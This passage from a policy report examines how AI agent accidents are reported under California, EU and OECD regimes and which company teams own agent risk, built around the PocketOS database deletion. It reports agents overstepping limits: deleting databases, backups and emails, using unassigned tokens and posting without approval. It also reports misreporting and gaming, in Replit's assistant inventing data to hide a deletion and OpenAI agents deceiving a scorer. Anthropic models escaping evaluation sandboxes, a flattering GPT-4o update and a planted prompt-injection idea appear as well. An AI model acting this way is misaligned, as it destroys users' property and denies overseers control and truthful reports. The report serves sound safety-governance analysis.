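A far larger accident, such as an agent mistakenly deleting records worth $2 billion, might not qualify either. A mistake isn't theft or extortion, so the deletion would count only if it was a cyberattack or if the agent had evaded someone's control. The Legislature mentions "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses in its findings, but the law covers few cases where an agent simply guesses wrong. It also excludes the death of the man with chest pain who follows a chatbot's advice, because nobody lost control of the chatbot.

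The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes closer. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer in exercises designed to test hacking, not deception. It is debatable whether the scorer counts as part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", and whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer is the company that trained the model, so in a case like PocketOS the duty would fall on Anthropic and not on Cursor or Railway, which know more about what happened.

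### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm but requires reports about fewer kinds of system. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The definition doesn't require an attacker or a minimum number of victims.

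If the PocketOS deletion had happened to a company in the EU, its lawyers could argue about whether a database is property and whether a loss that lasted about two days was serious. The recovery wouldn't automatically rule the case out, because the harm has to be irreversible only when it affects critical infrastructure.

But Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only from providers of high-risk systems. The Act classes AI for sorting job applications as high-risk, so a hiring system that unintentionally marked down people with foreign names could cause a reportable incident. A general coding agent isn't clearly high-risk, so even if the deletion meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, Cursor might have no duty under this article to report it.

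Anthropic might still have its own duty to report. The European Commission (2025) notes that Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover that duty, so it gives little help on when a model's developer must report an accident in another company's product.

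The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the duty under Article 73, which aims to detect risks early and make companies accountable. An amending law has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even if Article 73 itself is in force, it probably has little to apply to until those dates.

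### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's monitor has the lowest threshold of the three, and the PocketOS deletion meets it. Its entry classifies the deletion as an AI incident because an AI system was involved and the harm to property was real, not just potential. The entry doesn't mention a minimum loss, and nobody had to file a report.

The monitor includes similar accidents. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* describes how Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database in 2025 while working for Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. The assistant ignored his explicit instructions not to alter the code, then invented data to cover up the deletion. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* describes how Anthropic's Claude Code deleted Alexey Grigorev's live systems and their backups while moving his websites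 to a new server. It did so by running destructive commands in Terraform, a program that sets up and removes cloud infrastructure.

These three entries show that agents can delete databases without being attacked. They are less useful for careful analysis, because AI wrote the explanations and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official views. The Replit entry lists the cause as "malfunction and misuse", but the misuse it describes is the assistant's disobedience, not anything Lemkin did. Its tags include accountability, privacy and transparency, while the other two entries have only "Safety" and "Robustness & digital security". Counting incidents by tag could therefore show differences that come from the labelling rather than the accidents.

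The monitor also can't include an accident that nobody makes public. Crane published his account, but a company that recovers quickly and worries about its reputation may tell no one.

### Where an outside report could go

Suppose a freelance programmer asks a coding agent to fix a login problem on a test system. The agent finds a token in an unrelated file and uses it to delete a test volume. She repeats the task five times, and the agent does the same thing in two of those runs. Nobody has attacked her, and she has lost nothing important, but she has found the behaviour that led PocketOS to lose its database. She wants to tell the company that developed the model.

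Many technology companies run disclosure programmes that let outsiders report security flaws, sometimes for a reward. Reviewers usually want to know how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and they need steps that reproduce it. The programmer's report involves no attacker, and her steps reproduce the behaviour only two times in five. She could improve the report's chances of being accepted by showing that an attacker could cause the same behaviour, for example by planting a line in a document that makes the agent use the token. The company might then fix the prompt injection but not the original behaviour.

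Judging by their positions, the four largest likely recipients could give her different answers. Google counts accidents as rogue actions, so her report fits its terminology. Anthropic doesn't consider such cases conventional bugs, so they fit awkwardly in a bug programme. OpenAI, and reportedly Microsoft, think that existing incident categories don't always fit what agents do. None of these statements sets the scope of a disclosure programme, which each company decides for itself.

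A separate programme for safety flaws would help her only if it accepted harmful actions that no attacker had caused. A programme that paid only for *jailbreaks*, which are deliberate ways of getting a model to break its rules, would not help her. The most useful rule would state explicitly that the programme accepts reports of an agent using access nobody gave it or destroying something without being asked, even if the behaviour doesn't happen every time.

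She could also try the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which assigns identifying numbers to publicly known software flaws. The catalogue lists flaws in products, not accidents, so the event wouldn't qualify. A token with more power than its owner could reasonably know about has a better chance of being listed, because a thief could exploit it too. The agent's tendency to use whatever token it finds probably wouldn't be listed, because it is model behavior that may vary with the wording of the task, and customers can't install a patch for it.

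According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network called in their filings to NIST for shared infrastructure that includes a similar database of AI vulnerabilities. Such a database would help the programmer if its editors counted unreliable behaviour as a vulnerability, as the Princeton researchers do.

California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but a deleted test volume falls far below the threshold. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The OECD's monitor wouldn't include the case unless she published it, and even then there was no real harm to record. So the incident could go unrecorded in all of these systems even if she did everything right.

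### Reporting modelled on aviation

Aviation collects this kind of report through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses in confidence. Princeton University's filing to NIST credits ASRS with "enormous safety gains" and proposes a similar system for AI agents. Each report would identify the type of reliability failure, for example that an agent behaved inconsistently or didn't predict that it was likely to fail.

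This reporting model suits harm without an attacker because people can file a report without proving anyone's intent or waiting for a serious loss. If the PocketOS agent had deleted only a staging volume, as it apparently meant to, a report could have warned other companies about powerful tokens before anyone lost customer data.

Identifying the type of failure would be harder. The agent's guess about staging looks like a failure to recognise its own uncertainty, but nobody can tell whether its behaviour was inconsistent without running the same task again. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme for an event on AI incidents, lists a talk on this problem by Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity. He argues that an investigation will fail unless the conditions needed to reproduce the agent's behaviour were recorded before anything went wrong. A useful report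 would therefore need the exact model version, the instructions, the available tools and the log of actions, and many victims won't have all of these.

Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute compared how AI incidents are documented with practice in aviation and cybersecurity. In her abstract for the same event, she writes that existing records contain too little information about the systems involved and rely on second-hand accounts. Such accounts can introduce errors, as with the OECD's mistaken figure for the length of the PocketOS outage. She recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and confidential reporting.

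More reports wouldn't necessarily show which agents are dangerous. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, writes in his abstract that little can be learned from incidents in isolation about how likely they are to happen again. Suppose one coding agent has caused 12 known deletions in 60 million tasks, and another has caused three in one million. Their rates are 0.2 and 3 deletions per million tasks, so the second agent is 15 times as likely to cause a deletion per task. To make this comparison possible, companies would have to publish how much their agents are used as well as how often the agents fail, but companies may regard usage as a trade secret.

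Keeping reports confidential may encourage people to report, but it also means other companies learn less from them. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection, shows that from 2027 the state will publish an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. A company could learn from such a summary how many models escaped control the previous year, but not that it should check its tokens.

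Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, warned at the NIST event that people confuse incident reporting with information-sharing and may build systems that do neither well. California's system looks designed mainly to inform the government. The ASRS is a better model for warning other users, because it publishes individual reports after removing names. Riggs and colleagues report that some commenters wanted the US government to help with information-sharing.

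The main objection to copying aviation is the number of errors. If a large company's agents carried out 100,000 tasks a day and made a mistake in one of every 50, staff would have 2,000 mistakes to report each day. At 15 minutes each, the reports would take 500 hours, the full working day of more than 60 people. Most reports would describe misfiled documents and badly formatted tables, and the people reading them could easily miss the one about a token.

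Software could write many of the reports from the agent's logs, which would save much of the staff time. But somebody would still have to read the reports, and the logs may contain customers' private data.

Requiring a minimum loss would cut the number of reports, but it would exclude the near misses that make aviation's reporting system useful. Choosing reports by what the agent did would be better. A company could report every case in which an agent used access that nobody had given it, got around a restriction, or destroyed or disclosed something without being asked. If one mistake in 100 fit that description, the company would spend five hours a day writing 20 reports. This rule would cover the freelance programmer's test volume and the PocketOS deletion, whether the PocketOS agent hit staging or production.

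The rule would miss some serious accidents. The agent that deleted 530 emails had both permission and an order to delete emails, so a company would need to extend the rule to large, irreversible actions that the user says were a mistake. Harmful conversations would need different criteria, because a chatbot that encourages a delusion doesn't use anybody's token, and the user may not know there is anything to report.

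## Which teams own the risk inside companies

An accident report does little good unless some team has to act on it. Companies usually call that team the "owner" of the risk, but the word covers three jobs that different people often do.

### Setting, building and responding

Someone has to decide how much risk the company will accept, for example whether a coding agent may delete storage volumes without approval. Engineers have to build defences that keep the risk within that limit, such as access tokens with narrow permissions and delayed deletion. When harm occurs anyway, someone has to stop the agent, restore the data and tell the people affected.

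Suppose a retailer's directors decide that no agent may delete production data without approval. The engineers build an approval step but exempt overnight scripts, because nobody is awake to approve them. At 3 a.m. an agent deletes the price list through one of those scripts. The security analyst on call can shut the agent down but lacks permission to restore the database, so the shop stays closed until morning. The directors, the engineers and the analyst could each claim to own this risk and still blame someone else for the failure.

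Also, the people who notice a problem may not have a duty to stop it. OpenAI's staff looked into the security alert in June but let the test continue.

### Amazon's outages and Meta's exposed data

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, went down in one of its 39 regions. The Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says it learns from such incidents through its long-standing Correction of Error process, whether or not they affect customers. Its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

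According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee described at least two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon calls the report of a second AWS outage false. The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, because the wrong permissions made the damage possible, but an engineer with the same permissions might have acted differently.

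In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week, including one that lasted six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document staff had prepared for a meeting about them. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that the later version left this out.

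Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that no AI-written code was to blame. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one team's mistake affect more than it should have. That is a good reason to fix the systems, but the bad advice still seems to be one of the causes.

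Amazon's retail technology leaders reviewed the incidents at their weekly operations meeting, but it's unclear how much they changed. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes press reports that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this and says only that it updated its internal guidance.

A similar incident happened at Meta the same month. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum, and the agent posted its answer there without approval. An employee followed the incorrect advice. For almost two hours, staff could access company and user data they weren't authorised to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

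Meta rated this a "SEV1" security incident, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and that the engineer could have avoided the problem if they had known better or done other checks. The Information, which broke the story, had seen an internal incident report, so Meta's staff had formally recorded the case.

At both Meta and Amazon, an employee trusted bad advice from an internal AI tool, and both companies pointed to the employee's mistake. But Meta treated its case as a security incident, while Amazon treated its case as an operational one. The most likely reason is that Meta's incident exposed data and Amazon's disrupted a website. NIST's definition of information security includes availability, so it would cover both incidents.

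Meta also seems to rate cases more by their consequences than by how badly the agent behaved. A month earlier, an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from a Meta employee's inbox without permission. That is a more direct failure than posting bad advice, but only one person lost mail, and The Verge reports no severity rating for the case. It also doesn't name the team that handled the SEV1 incident. Staff can use a severity rating to judge how quickly to respond, but someone still has to decide who repairs the agent.

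### How Anthropic and Amazon divide the work

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides its preparations into four areas. Security covers theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models, while Safeguards covers their dangerous use, both in products and inside the company. Alignment is meant to keep the models from causing harm autonomously. Policy covers proposals for governments. An accident like the PocketOS deletion would fall under Alignment, although a security team would know most of the remedies. Anthropic says that many of its goals will require departments to work together.

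In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Anthropic had concluded that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its access controls. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

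These moves began before Anthropic knew about the break-ins it disclosed in July, and they didn't prevent them. Anthropic admits that the effort missed its model evaluations, above all those run by outside partners, which is where the break-ins happened. The 150 added engineers couldn't fix this gap because nobody had assigned it to them. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the earliest break-in went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

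Anthropic has had a similar problem with *training environments*, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. Individual staff own the environments, and others review them. By spring, staff were producing environments faster than reviewers could check them, so in April the company froze all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and rebuilt the review process to require owners to have every repaired environment recertified. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Having separate reviewers helps only if they have enough time to investigate.

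After July, Anthropic explicitly required its outside testers to verify before each test that the sandbox is sealed and that the model can complete the task. Testers must also monitor the run and end it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. Anthropic deployed a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person, and it is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

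These changes mostly concern security, but Anthropic also attributes the incidents to alignment failures. In its September assessment, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests for it. One test gives the model a badly configured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether it looks for a forbidden one.

Amazon, which also develops AI models, appears to divide responsibility for incidents by service. Its retail leaders reviewed the shopping site's problems, while AWS dealt with the Cost Explorer incident. This gives each incident to people who know the system that broke. But if the same coding tool gives bad advice in both businesses, the people handling each incident may not notice the connection.

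### What the surveys can show

The most direct evidence on ownership comes from Trellix, a security company, which surveyed 600 chief information security officers (CISOs) on several continents, all at firms with more than 1,000 employees. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reported in October 2026 that 78 per cent included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Machine identities are the accounts that programs use to log in. They existed long before AI agents, so some companies may have adopted this definition for older software.

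Ninety-two per cent of the CISOs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown during the year, and 69 per cent worried about their own liability. The accountability figure covers careless and dishonest employees as well as agents, and it doesn't show whether the CISOs also gained any authority over these risks.

Trellix found that AI or autonomous systems accounted for 28 per cent of insider incidents on average, compared with 43 per cent for careless people and 29 per cent for deliberate abuse. Trellix probably gave every company equal weight, which can make the average misleading. Suppose agents caused both of one company's two incidents and five of another's 100. The average of the two companies' shares is 52.5 per cent, but agents caused only seven of the 102 incidents, or about 7 per cent.

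In the Trellix survey, 587 of 600 companies (98 per cent) reported an insider incident in the past year. In PwC's *Insider risk* (2026), a survey of the consultancy's clients, only 33 per cent did. The two surveys probably covered different kinds of company and counted different things as incidents. Trellix also sells security products, so it benefits if companies see insiders as a widespread danger.

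Other surveys of security staff give mixed results on how companies treat agents. Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) found that 78 per cent of 650 CISOs had created dedicated security teams for AI agents. Security MEA's *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact* describes a survey of 725 IT and cybersecurity professionals for Gurucul, which sells insider-risk software. Only 45 per cent said their organisations classed AI copilots and generative AI tools as insider risk. This may be lower than Trellix's 78 per cent partly because a copilot that only drafts text is less like an employee than an agent with its own login is.

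Privacy professionals give a very different answer about who is in charge. AdExchanger cites research by the IAPP, their professional association, in which 67 per cent said the privacy function had the main responsibility for AI governance. The IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) describes a 2025 survey of the association's own members, which more than 600 people in 45 countries answered. If the 67 per cent comes from a similar group, it has the same weakness as Trellix's figures, because people tend to know their own department's duties best.

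Both answers can also be true, since a CISO may be accountable for incidents involving agents while the privacy office writes the company's AI policy. Neither survey shows which of them decides whether an agent may delete a storage volume. Separate IAPP research found that half of AI governance professionals typically work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and that there is no clear best practice for where to put them.

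Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that most businesses have a sense of who owns AI risk, but few know what happens when the risk becomes an incident. Schellman is an audit firm that sells AI governance services. Similarly, only 43 per cent of respondents to a poll by ISACA, an association for IT audit and governance professionals, were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators.

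None of these surveys is aimed at product engineers, who would have to build many of the defences. The surveys also don't compare accident rates under different arrangements, so the case for any arrangement depends mostly on reasoning and individual examples.

### Four ways to assign the work

A security chief is a natural choice for responding to accidents, since security staff already handle emergencies and insider risk. But Trellix's respondents took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Accidents as fast as the PocketOS deletion need defences already in place, and a security chief may have no authority to make engineers delay a launch or retrain a model.

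Security teams may also not know which agents exist. In TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks*, Rob Juncker of Mimecast describes an employee who gave a research agent their own login. The agent began copying the company's files to a cloud storage account, and continued after the employee left because nobody had disabled the login. Juncker doesn't name the company, and Mimecast sells security products. Still, the story shows how the employee who creates an agent, the manager who handles the departure and the IT staff who close accounts can all fail to shut it down.

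A product team can often fix problems sooner, because its engineers know why the system works as it does. It can also judge whether a safeguard would ruin the product. But the people who want to launch a feature then also decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, OpenAI gave good product metrics more weight than its testers' doubts when it launched a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

Product teams can also miss patterns. If 20 teams each have one near miss a year with a token that grants too much access, each team sees an isolated mistake, but the company has had 20. Amazon described its March outages as "separate, unrelated operational issues", whereas the earlier version of its internal document reportedly described a trend. A reviewer from outside the retail business would have been better able to test both claims.

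A central AI governance office can collect such cases and set one limit for the whole company. It can keep a list of agents, require the same tests everywhere and settle disputes between departments. Staff with a background in privacy would understand why an agent shouldn't work out employees' salaries from documents it is allowed to read. They might know much less about what a cloud token can delete, and the office probably wouldn't have anyone on call overnight. Engineers would also still have to change the permissions to enforce a policy against deleting production data.

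The remaining option is to assign cases to teams by their consequences. Exposed data would go to security, a failed service to the engineers who run it, and harm to a chatbot user to trust and safety. This avoids arguing about intent while the damage continues. A company can also use likely consequences to decide who must approve an action beforehand. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect critical areas such as revenue, legal compliance and customers' experience, although it presents as fact the approval rule that Amazon denies.

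*The AI Risk Matrix* (Campbell and Siegel, 2025) offers a way to rate a system before anything goes wrong. It combines the user's intent, from benevolent to hostile, with the system's responsibility, from minor to catastrophic, and how independently the model acts. A model's rating can change when a company gives it new tools, such as a web browser. The PocketOS case would combine a benevolent user with an agent with a lot of responsibility, so the user's good intentions would not make it low-risk. The matrix doesn't assign cases to teams, so a company would have to add that step.

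Routing works poorly when an accident has several consequences or none. The PocketOS deletion caused an outage, billing errors and missing bookings, which could go to three departments. If the agent had deleted only a staging volume, with no serious consequence, perhaps nobody would have received the case. Severity scales can also cause confusion, since "Sev 1" is the highest level for such incidents at Amazon but the second-highest at Meta.

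A company could fix much of this by routing cases according to the damage they could have caused, and by keeping one person responsible for each case until another team accepts it. It would still need somebody to set a common limit and engineers to enforce it. For agents that can change important records, a central office should probably set the limit, product engineers build the defences and security staff respond. The security staff would need permission to stop an agent without waiting for its product team. That permission is easier to grant if they can isolate one agent without shutting down everything around it. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, who sells such a service, describes it in IT Brew.

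### Who could have prevented the PocketOS loss

At PocketOS, the three jobs were split among four companies. The table lists the team at each company that was probably best placed to prevent the loss.

| Company | Team | What it could have done | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model developer | Alignment | Train and test the model to stop when a login fails and to ask before deleting anything | Inference from Anthropic's division of work |
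| Cursor, coding tool | Engineers who build the agent's guardrails | Block the command or require a person's approval | Crane quotes Cursor's claims about its guardrails; the team is inference |
| Railway, hosting provider | Engineers responsible for the API and tokens | Delay deletions and make narrow tokens the easy choice | Abdelwahab describes both weaknesses; the team is inference |
| PocketOS, customer | Whoever ran its infrastructure, probably including Crane | Keep the token away from the agent and a recent backup outside Railway | Crane describes the stored token and the old backup; the remedy is inference |

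The team names in every row are inferred, because the public accounts describe companies and systems, not departments. The first two rows are the least certain. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the model developer's responsibility for a later article.

Anthropic's alignment staff could have made a deletion like this less likely for every customer, but they couldn't have known about Crane's token. Cursor's engineers were closer to the deletion, and Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy production environments. But the agent sent its command as an ordinary web request, which a filter looking for familiar deletion commands might not have recognised. Requiring approval for every web request would have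 been safer, but it would have interrupted a lot of harmless work.

The evidence is strongest for Railway, because it later built the missing defence. Its old API carried out valid commands without asking for confirmation because, as Abdelwahab explains, automated deployment scripts relied on that behaviour. A confirmation step could have broken those scripts. A 48-hour delay lets a script finish and gives the customer time to undo a mistake, so Railway could have protected its customers without making automation depend on a person.

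Railway also recommends a newer connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's computer. This would help if it replaced the old tokens, but an agent with the new connection can still use an old, powerful token it finds in a file.

PocketOS's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, questions why the company kept a token in its code. Crane had already said he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do, which is a reasonable defence if Railway's process gave no warning. But that doesn't explain why his newest usable backup was three months old. A daily copy with another provider would have limited the missing data to about a day's bookings, though it wouldn't have stopped the deletion.

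PocketOS is a small business and may have had no separate teams to assign any of this to. Crane himself created the token and helped customers recover. A company of that size depends heavily on its suppliers' default settings. By making deletion through its API immediate, Railway also made a decision about risk for customers who may not have known that a decision was needed.
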